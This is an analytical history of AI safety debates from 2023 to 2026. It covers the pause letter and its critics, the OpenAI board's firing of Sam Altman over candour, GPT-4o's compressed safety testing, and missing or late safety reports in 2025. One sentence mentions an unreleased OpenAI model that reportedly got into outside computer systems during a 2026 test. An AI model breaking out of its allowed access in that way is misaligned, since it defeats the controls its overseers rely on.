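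The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting several experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Both signed it, as did researchers at Google's DeepMind, according to Inquirer's *Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4* (2023). Most headlines focused on two other signatories, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image generators, also signed.

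On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers in *Fortune*. Two days later, Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil (2023) claimed over 30,000 in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. Other counts reached 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The lower figures probably include only names that the institute had checked. It had good reason to check because pranksters had added Yann LeCun of Meta and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

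### Why the early signers signed

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked people why they had signed the letter. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven responded. The students interviewed 21 of them, and the rest filled in questionnaires.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and they all thought companies were moving too fast.

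Much of these signatories' worry was about products. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, remarked that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. Many wanted limits on public access to the largest models. Phillip Isola of MIT said he would be more comfortable if the work were happening only in research, and Barto wanted strong rules for industry that did not inhibit research. Yet they had signed a request for almost the opposite, a pause on the largest training runs that would have left the products on sale. A few shared the gravest fear in the letter. James Koppel, who runs a training business for software engineers, thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

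The study was a course paper without peer review, and only about a quarter of the people the students approached replied. The institute had personally invited many of the early signers, so their answers are a poor guide to the views of the thousands who signed later. None of the students' rating questions covered extinction, so the "large majority" depends on how the students interpreted the conversations and written answers. The quotations are firmer evidence because the interviewees approved how the students had represented them. According to MIT News, Will Knight wrote about the study in Wired, saying that relatively few signers saw AI as a looming threat to humanity.

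Some coverage gave a different impression of the request. In April, Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* carried a link headed "Tech CEO warns AI risks 'human extinction' as experts rally behind six-month pause". New Lines Magazine described the request as "an immediate halt to AI development", which the letter had expressly ruled out. The headline of BBC's *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* left out the GPT-4 threshold, though the article described the request accurately. Reuters reported it accurately from the start.

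The letter never uses the word "extinction", but the institute asked in it whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and build nonhuman minds that might "replace us". The doomsday theme in press coverage was therefore already in the letter. In Entman's terms, the institute chose the frame, and signers with quite different worries lent it their authority.

### Present harms and hype

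Some of the angriest critics were people whose research the institute had cited. The first item in the letter's list of sources was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Mitchell and their two co-authors replied through DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines and draws attention away from harm already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the mass taking of data. They wanted rules that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

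Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan responded to the letter's fears in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. The institute feared floods of machine-made propaganda, but they thought people trusting wrong answers was the larger danger. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. Where the institute feared the end of work, they saw power moving from workers to a few companies, which had used artists' pictures without paying. They worried about hackers hijacking AI assistants rather than a loss of control over civilisation. They thought a pause on new models would fix none of these problems. They also thought the letter gave the companies free advertising by making their tools seem far more powerful than they were.

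The institute replied in its FAQ that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were compatible. They are, but the critics were right about the remedy, since a halt to training does nothing about a product already on the market. They were less fair in saying that the letter addressed none of the current harms, because it made demands about liability and watermarks. Their charge of hype was reasonable about GPT-4 in 2023, but it is harder to defend for later systems now that an unreleased OpenAI model has gotten into outside computer systems during a 2026 test.

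### Whether a pause could work

Other critics accepted that AI carried risks but thought a pause would fail or backfire. Andrew Ng argued in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* that companies would not stop unless governments forced them, and that government intervention would do even more damage to competition and innovation. He also doubted that six months would make much difference, because he expected human-level AI to take decades.

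The most common objection was that a pause would benefit others. One opponent quoted in ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) warned that it would let China get ahead of the United States. Fortune reported in July 2023 that BCS, the British professional body for computing, had called the idea unrealistic and said it "played into the hands of bad actors". A blog post, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that because the limit was set exactly at GPT-4, it would mainly restrict OpenAI and give everyone else time to catch up, including the employers of some signers.

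The institute answered that six months is too short for others to catch up. But it also conceded in its FAQ that the safety rules and new institutions would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough to create them might well be long enough for rivals to catch up, and the institute did not explain how to avoid this. Even people who think AI might destroy the world disagreed in a debate later that year about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible and whether it would make things better or worse, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*.

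The institute believed that the labs wanted to pause but felt competitive pressure to continue. If so, they were in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and a public appeal does not change its payoffs. A deal holds only if somebody can check compliance and punish violations. This is evidently why the letter called for a verifiable pause backed by a government moratorium, but no government offered to impose one, and Britain had just ruled out a dedicated AI regulator.

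An appeal can help when a company prefers to be careful as long as its rival is. Peter Reiner, a signer whom the MIT students interviewed, hoped for something like this when he said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He thought they had slowed down but admitted that it was impossible to know. Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot to more people in May 2023.

### Leaders who kept building

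Sam Altman responded to the letter on 13 April at an MIT event. He agreed with parts of it but said it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Business Insider, he said OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release. He also denied a claim in an earlier version of the letter that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and said it would not do so "for some time". In May he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had no plans to start training it within six months.

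For part of 2023, then, OpenAI may have come close to doing what the institute had asked without ever agreeing to it. But Altman's denial covered only GPT-5. He volunteered that the company was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. OpenAI released those products whether or not it was training a larger model.

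Musk, who signed the letter, founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March, nearly two weeks before the letter's date, according to a Nevada business filing described in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. He had reportedly also bought thousands of processors for an AI project at Twitter. In June he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view for the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He publicly presented xAI on 12 July. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival company Inflection AI, said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signs a call for a pause while trying to speed up his own work (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

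xAI released its chatbot, Grok, seven months after the letter. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* noted drily that the release broke none of the letter's terms, since the six months were over and xAI itself said Grok was weaker than GPT-4. During Musk's later court battle with OpenAI, a lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk called it "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

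Musk's conduct does not prove that he was lying about the danger, because someone who sincerely wants everybody to stop, and expects that nobody will, has a reason to keep building. But he stood to gain if OpenAI stopped, and he kept quiet about it. The institute also came under suspicion because the Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

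### One sentence in May

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the lab heads Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune that many of them had not signed the March letter.

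They probably preferred this statement because it expressed the fear that the March letter had only hinted at, but made none of the letter's demands. A chief executive could sign it without delaying a model release. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, described it as a "coming out" for industry leaders who had worried in private. By July, Hendrycks was advising Musk's xAI.

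Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, thought the companies were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from their practices, according to CJR. An editorial in Nature, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argued that doomsday talk spurs countries to compete for AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Both effects are plausible, but neither shows that the signers were insincere. Altman had said months earlier that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", and Hinton no longer had a product to sell. A better complaint is that executives who believed the sentence had announced no change in how they tested or released their models.

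### What had changed by September

No lab announced a pause in response to the March letter. When the six months ran out, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* reported that AI development was "still charging ahead", but judged that the letter had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Voters were telling pollsters they were worried about AI, the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, and Britain was preparing a summit on the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) to have started the global conversation about AI risk.

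ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have worried people without the letter, and the EU was drafting its AI law before either came out, so crediting the letter with starting public concern or regulation claims too much. The letter did give reporters a simple demand and famous names to attach to it. By the end of May, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), which was critical of the trend, was already calling 2023 the year extinction risk "went mainstream".

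Hoffman told Axios that the letter's writers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost the trust of the developers they needed to persuade. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed, said there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but "not enough action". He complained that no new laws had passed and that no major company had agreed to open its training data to scrutiny.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task" and was now placing his hopes in the British summit. He also cited China, where chatbots need official approval, as proof that governments can slow releases if they want to. In 2026, when several company leaders called for slowing down, Musk proposed that rival labs review each other's models before release, with government as a last resort, according to Fortune.

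## OpenAI from the firing of Sam Altman to the launch of GPT-4o

The extinction statement of May 2023 required no sacrifice from its signers, and *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published that October, deals with why that matters. Helen Toner wrote it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. She sat on OpenAI's board and was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the policy research group that published the paper. Most of the paper concerns governments, but one of its three case studies covers companies that release language models. On 17 November, Toner and three other directors fired Sam Altman, and many reporters took the paper as a clue to the reason.

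### Caution that costs something

A careless company can call itself responsible as easily as a careful one can. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner therefore looked at costly signals, which they define as statements or actions for which the sender "will pay a price", whether political, reputational or monetary, if they back down or break a promise. They distinguish four kinds of costly signals.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
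|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | on breaking a public promise | a public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | at the start | large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | later, over time | accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | at the start, with a chance to recover the money | investment in models that people can interpret |

Suppose that delaying a release loses a company $50 million in sales. A company that fears an accident thinks the extra testing is worth $80 million, while one that only wants to look careful values the appearance at $20 million. Only the first company delays, so customers can infer from the delay that it fears an accident. If the delay cost only $10 million, both companies would delay and customers couldn't tell them apart.

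The paper contrasts OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, which researchers received well. But the paper argues that the card did little to convince a wider audience that OpenAI put safety first, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a quiet "research preview" and had built it on a model that customers were already using, but the launch set off the rush at Google and elsewhere. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, giving up revenue to avoid what the paper called "frantic corner-cutting".

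The comparison is somewhat hard on OpenAI, because it sets an effect the company did not foresee against a deliberate choice by Anthropic. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that "not all signals are intentional". A delay also signals nothing until outsiders hear about it. Still, it was unusual for a director to suggest in print that a competitor had done better on safety, which her board was there to protect.

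### Five days in November

OpenAI's structure was a promise that tied the company's hands. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both. By November 2023, half of the directors were independent and held no shares in OpenAI. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and its duty was to the mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI could point to this board when people doubted that a company with billions from Microsoft would put safety before profit.

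In an email reported by The New York Times, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner for her paper and that it was dangerous while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she told the board she wished she had phrased some of it better. According to a New Yorker account relayed in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Altman then set directors against each other to get her off the board.

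The board had six members. Altman, chairman Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The independent directors were Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

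Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned. By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit, and OpenAI's employees circulated a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned. More than 700 people signed within three days, according to CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board.

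The employees wrote in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that the company's destruction could be "consistent with" its mission. That position is defensible for a nonprofit with a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, but it had little hope of persuading several hundred people whose jobs were at stake. CJR mentions a planned share offering that would have valued OpenAI at nearly $90 billion, so employees with shares also had financial reasons to want Altman back that had little to do with their views on safety. The board had the legal power to fire him, but its decision lasted less than five days.

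### Safety against speed

The directors would not explain the firing, so reporters looked for a cause. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that Altman and the board had disagreed over commercialisation, AI safety and the speed of development, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. Reuters suggested that a research project called Q*, which could apparently do basic mathematics, might have alarmed the board. The Wall Street Journal traced the firing to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophe.

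CJR gathered these theories on 30 November. It contrasted a "take-it-slow" Toner with the "move-fast-and-break-things" attitude people associated with Altman, and concluded that those who favoured acceleration "appear to have won the day". The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought an attempt to slow AI down would end up speeding it up. The contrast between speed and caution suited the moment because the argument over the pause letter had already divided well-known people into those who wanted to slow down and those who did not. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, saw the competition between AI companies as "a race to the bottom".

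CJR was more careful than its conclusion suggests. It credited other outlets for its account of the quarrel over Toner's paper, and it noted that several sources had dismissed the Q* theory. It also noted that ChatGPT's success had divided OpenAI long before November, because the company now had to serve customers as well as do research. That account of the background is reasonable, but it does not show that the directors fired Altman for going too fast.

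### What the board meant by candour

Shear contradicted this framing on his first day. He had asked about the board's reasoning before taking the job, and he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", according to Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023). He also wrote that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Some readers noticed that the word "specific" left open the possibility of a general disagreement, and Shear had had very little time to learn the board's reasons. When Altman returned, Shear wrote that this path "maximized safety", as Fortune (2023) reported, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the return was a defeat for caution.

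In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the board had fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The lawyers also concluded that the November announcement had accurately stated the board's reasons.

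The investigators found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in firing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor, by then the board's chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

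This is strong evidence against the safety-against-speed story, but it has gaps. OpenAI released only its own summary of the findings, and Fortune (2024) noted how little it explained. The summary leaves unclear what Altman had said, to whom, or about what. Toner and McCauley answered in a joint statement, quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not dispute that trust had been the issue, but they thought it had broken down for good reason.

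Toner gave examples in a May 2024 interview for The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he gave the directors inaccurate information on several occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She rejected the theory that a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

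The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, since OpenAI had expected a minor release of a model already in use. The claim about safety processes is more serious, and a detail from a book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal supports it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

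These complaints explain how WilmerHale could truthfully report that no worry about a product had led to the firing, while Toner could truthfully say that some of the untruths had been about safety. The directors said they could not find out whether the company had followed its own rules. They did not say that Altman had released GPT-4 too early or that they wanted to stop a particular product. Part-time directors cannot test a model themselves, so a board that exists to enforce caution depends on what the chief executive tells it.

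Two days before the interview appeared, Toner and McCauley had criticised OpenAI's governance in The Economist, as Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* mentions. They had been part of the company's arrangement for withstanding the pressure of profit, and they argued that a company's self-governance could not reliably withstand it.

### A week to test GPT-4o

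The launch of GPT-4o supported the story of a conflict between safety and speed better than Altman's firing had. OpenAI released the model, which handled text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and offered it to free ChatGPT users as well. The launch was an early trial of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023, which required tests for dangerous abilities.

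In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed those tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. Employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to work. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

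The two accounts are compatible. A team can run every test on its list in a week, and in that sense OpenAI cut nothing. But a week leaves hardly any time to repeat a doubtful test or fix a fault, and managers who plan the launch party before the results are in have in effect assumed what those results will be. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the staff had nine days, and that an analysis completed after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. If so, the staff found the problem only after millions of people had the model.

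OpenAI published the system card in August, almost three months after the launch. The company rated GPT-4o "medium" for its ability to persuade people and "low" in the three other risk categories it tracked, and its framework allowed it to release models rated medium. These ratings therefore support OpenAI's decision to release the model, but not its release schedule.

OpenAI hurried part of the launch but was more careful with the new voice feature. It demonstrated the feature in May but did not release it with the model, and in June it postponed a first trial by a month, partly to improve the feature's ability to refuse certain content. Customers who had seen the demonstration complained about the wait, so the delay had a visible downside for OpenAI, which is the sort of evidence *Decoding Intentions* recommends looking for.

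### The safety team's departure

Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their departures the day after the launch. They had led OpenAI's superalignment team, formed in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. On 17 May Leike wrote that over the previous years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". News came out the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was moving its work into other research groups. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

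Leike's complaint was broader than GPT-4o, though its timing, within five days of the launch, made it easy to read as a verdict on that model. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, and that his team had struggled to get computing power for its research. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years, but people familiar with the matter told Fortune that the team never got close to that. Closing the superalignment team did not shorten any test of GPT-4o, because it worked on the control of future systems and a separate team tested new models before release.

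Leike's account is still good evidence about what OpenAI valued. He gave up a senior job to make it, which makes it more credible, and the promise about computing power was public and included a specific figure. By CSET's reasoning, a company that breaks such a promise should damage its reputation. OpenAI lost researchers and received bad press, but it kept gaining users.

Former employees also had reasons to keep quiet. Vox reported in May that OpenAI had asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused. Altman apologised and the company dropped the practice. In August two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI put profit and growth first while preventing workers from voicing concerns. They also asked how it protected whistleblowers. Because of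 the agreements, the public record of 2023 and early 2024 probably understates the complaints, but nobody can say by how much.

OpenAI changed its rules after the launch. Two weeks after GPT-4o came out, it formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September OpenAI removed him and let the committee supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, according to Morris (2024) in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. This was a new constraint on the company, and a more practical one than the old board had. The directors in 2023 could only fire the chief executive or put up with him, while the committee can delay a launch.

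### Testimony in 2026

Much of the earlier account rested on unnamed sources until Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission and presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's commitment to safety, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers put the events of 2023 before a jury to try to show that Altman was dishonest.

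The former directors kept to the explanation they had given in 2023 for firing Altman. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Sutskever confirmed that his 2023 memo to the board had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. If that is true, Altman used Toner's paper much as The New Yorker reported.

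Murati gave the most important new evidence on safety. In recorded testimony, she said that Altman told different people opposite things and had created "chaos" among executives (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her at more length). She also said he had been untruthful about whether a new model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that assessed risky releases. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, he had told her the legal department considered the review unnecessary. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the board fired Altman.

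Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, described another missed review, in which Microsoft used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed. The directors had counted the Indian release among their warning signs. Campbell also said that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and became more of a product company over time. She left in 2024, after OpenAI closed both her team and the superalignment team.

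Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also had grounds to question the witnesses' motives, since Murati and Sutskever had both founded their own AI companies after leaving OpenAI. But they testified under oath about events that had also damaged their own standing, and Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, before he had a rival company to promote.

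Sutskever and Murati both supported Altman's return, apparently while still believing their accusations against him. Sutskever testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati believed that OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Their explanations weaken the idea that the case for speed had won out over the case for caution. The staff revolt and Microsoft's offer made it impossible to save the company without reversing the board's decision, and even people who distrusted Altman chose the company.

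The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors had to decide Musk's claims about the nonprofit and its money, not whether the directors had been right to fire Altman or whether OpenAI had tested its models for long enough.

### Pace and oversight

Reporters were mostly wrong to explain the firing as a conflict between safety and speed. The board's announcement, WilmerHale's findings, Toner's interview and the sworn testimony all centre on trust, though they come from people on opposite sides of the dispute. The explanation also made the directors seem opposed to selling AI, although Shear said they supported it. Reporters were right that the company had changed since ChatGPT and that its safety reviews were at issue, and the testimony about GPT-4 Turbo and India makes this part of the story stronger than it was in 2023. The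 conflict between safety and speed describes the GPT-4o launch well, because managers set a date and testers had to work to it.

The mistake mattered because the way people describe a problem also suggests how to fix it. If the directors had only wanted OpenAI to slow down, the remedy was to delay products, and readers who liked the products could dismiss the affair as the work of a few nervous idealists. If the directors could not get reliable information, OpenAI needed a way for them to learn about a skipped review without relying on the chief executive. The new board created an anonymous whistleblower hotline in March 2024 and later gave the safety committee the power to delay a launch. That power is useful only if the committee learns of a problem before launch, and GPT-4o's testers had about a week to test it.

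## Shorter tests and late safety reports in 2025

The complaint that OpenAI had rushed safety work on GPT-4o to meet a launch date spread in 2025 to other models and companies. Competition had increased over the winter. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to download. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors wondered whether American companies needed so many chips.

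Governments were also putting less pressure on companies over safety. At an AI summit in Paris in February, US Vice President JD Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's agreement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) suggested that these political changes and rivalry between the companies might explain why some were retreating from earlier promises. In the two-company game, competition from DeepSeek increased the gain from releasing a model early, while the change in US policy reduced the penalty for doing so.

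### From months to days

The argument about testing time began on 11 April with the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight staff and outside testers of OpenAI's models said they now had days for work that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. Testers had days for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later that month, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One source said that OpenAI's managers were "just not prioritising public safety at all".

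OpenAI replied that it now tested more efficiently. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said automation had helped the company find a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the article, OpenAI expanded on this argument in its revised Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said developers could now improve a reasoning model with less new training, so better versions came out more often and the tests had to keep up. Every model covered by the framework would go through automated tests. Slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, would follow if the Safety Advisory Group wanted more evidence.

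This is partly convincing, because OpenAI had to invent many of its tests for GPT-4, while o3 succeeded a reasoning model it had already examined. The six months of testing for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 therefore did not cover the same work. But a person familiar with GPT-4's tests said, according to Windows Central, that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. Automated tests look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI describes them as measuring "proxies" for a dangerous ability. If the scores stay below a preset threshold, the advisory group may stop there.

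A more specific complaint concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a narrow subject. Testers can fine-tune a model on virology, for example, to find out how much it might help a determined attacker. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, weaker models. The safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that no common standard required such tests and that it documented what it did.

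Under the revised framework, OpenAI matches its tests to the access outsiders will have, so it would fine-tune a model if it planned to publish the weights. That rule is sensible as far as it goes, since an attacker who cannot fine-tune a model cannot make it more dangerous that way. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The timing looks bad, because OpenAI loosened the rule within days of a newspaper report that it was not following it.

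Testers also complained that they received "checkpoints", versions of a model that the company was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In its account of outside testing, OpenAI confirmed that it gives assessors early checkpoints, sometimes with fewer safeguards so that they can see what the underlying model can do. This access is useful, but assessors have to take the company's word that the model did not change much afterwards.

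Later accounts fit the testers' version better than Heidecke's. David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. When two other employees warned that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests, executives told them the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time (DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*).

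### Late, short and missing reports

A published safety report lets outsiders judge whether a short test was good enough. Google, OpenAI and others promised to publish such reports at the White House in July 2023, and xAI joined them in making a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In 2025, several models were released to the public without one.

| Model | Open to the public | Safety report |
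|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | late March, as a "preview" | six pages in mid-April, a longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | none planned |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August |

OpenAI had also published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool for long online investigations, weeks after the tool's release. Meta published a report with its Llama 4 model, but safety researchers criticised it as short and lacking detail.

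The White House commitments covered major models more powerful than the current best, and Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it had little room to argue that its promise did not apply. A Google spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the short version two weeks later. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called Google's report "meager" and said it reflected "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

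Google's defence depended on the word "preview". In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish one detailed report for each family of models after the family became generally available, and it repeated the plan when it updated the card in May. By this reasoning the June report was on time. But people could already use the preview through two Google products, with some limits, and Google was making the model widely available to American college students. Calling the model a preview did not make a dangerous answer any less harmful to them. Google had relied on the label "experiment" in a similar way for Bard in 2023.

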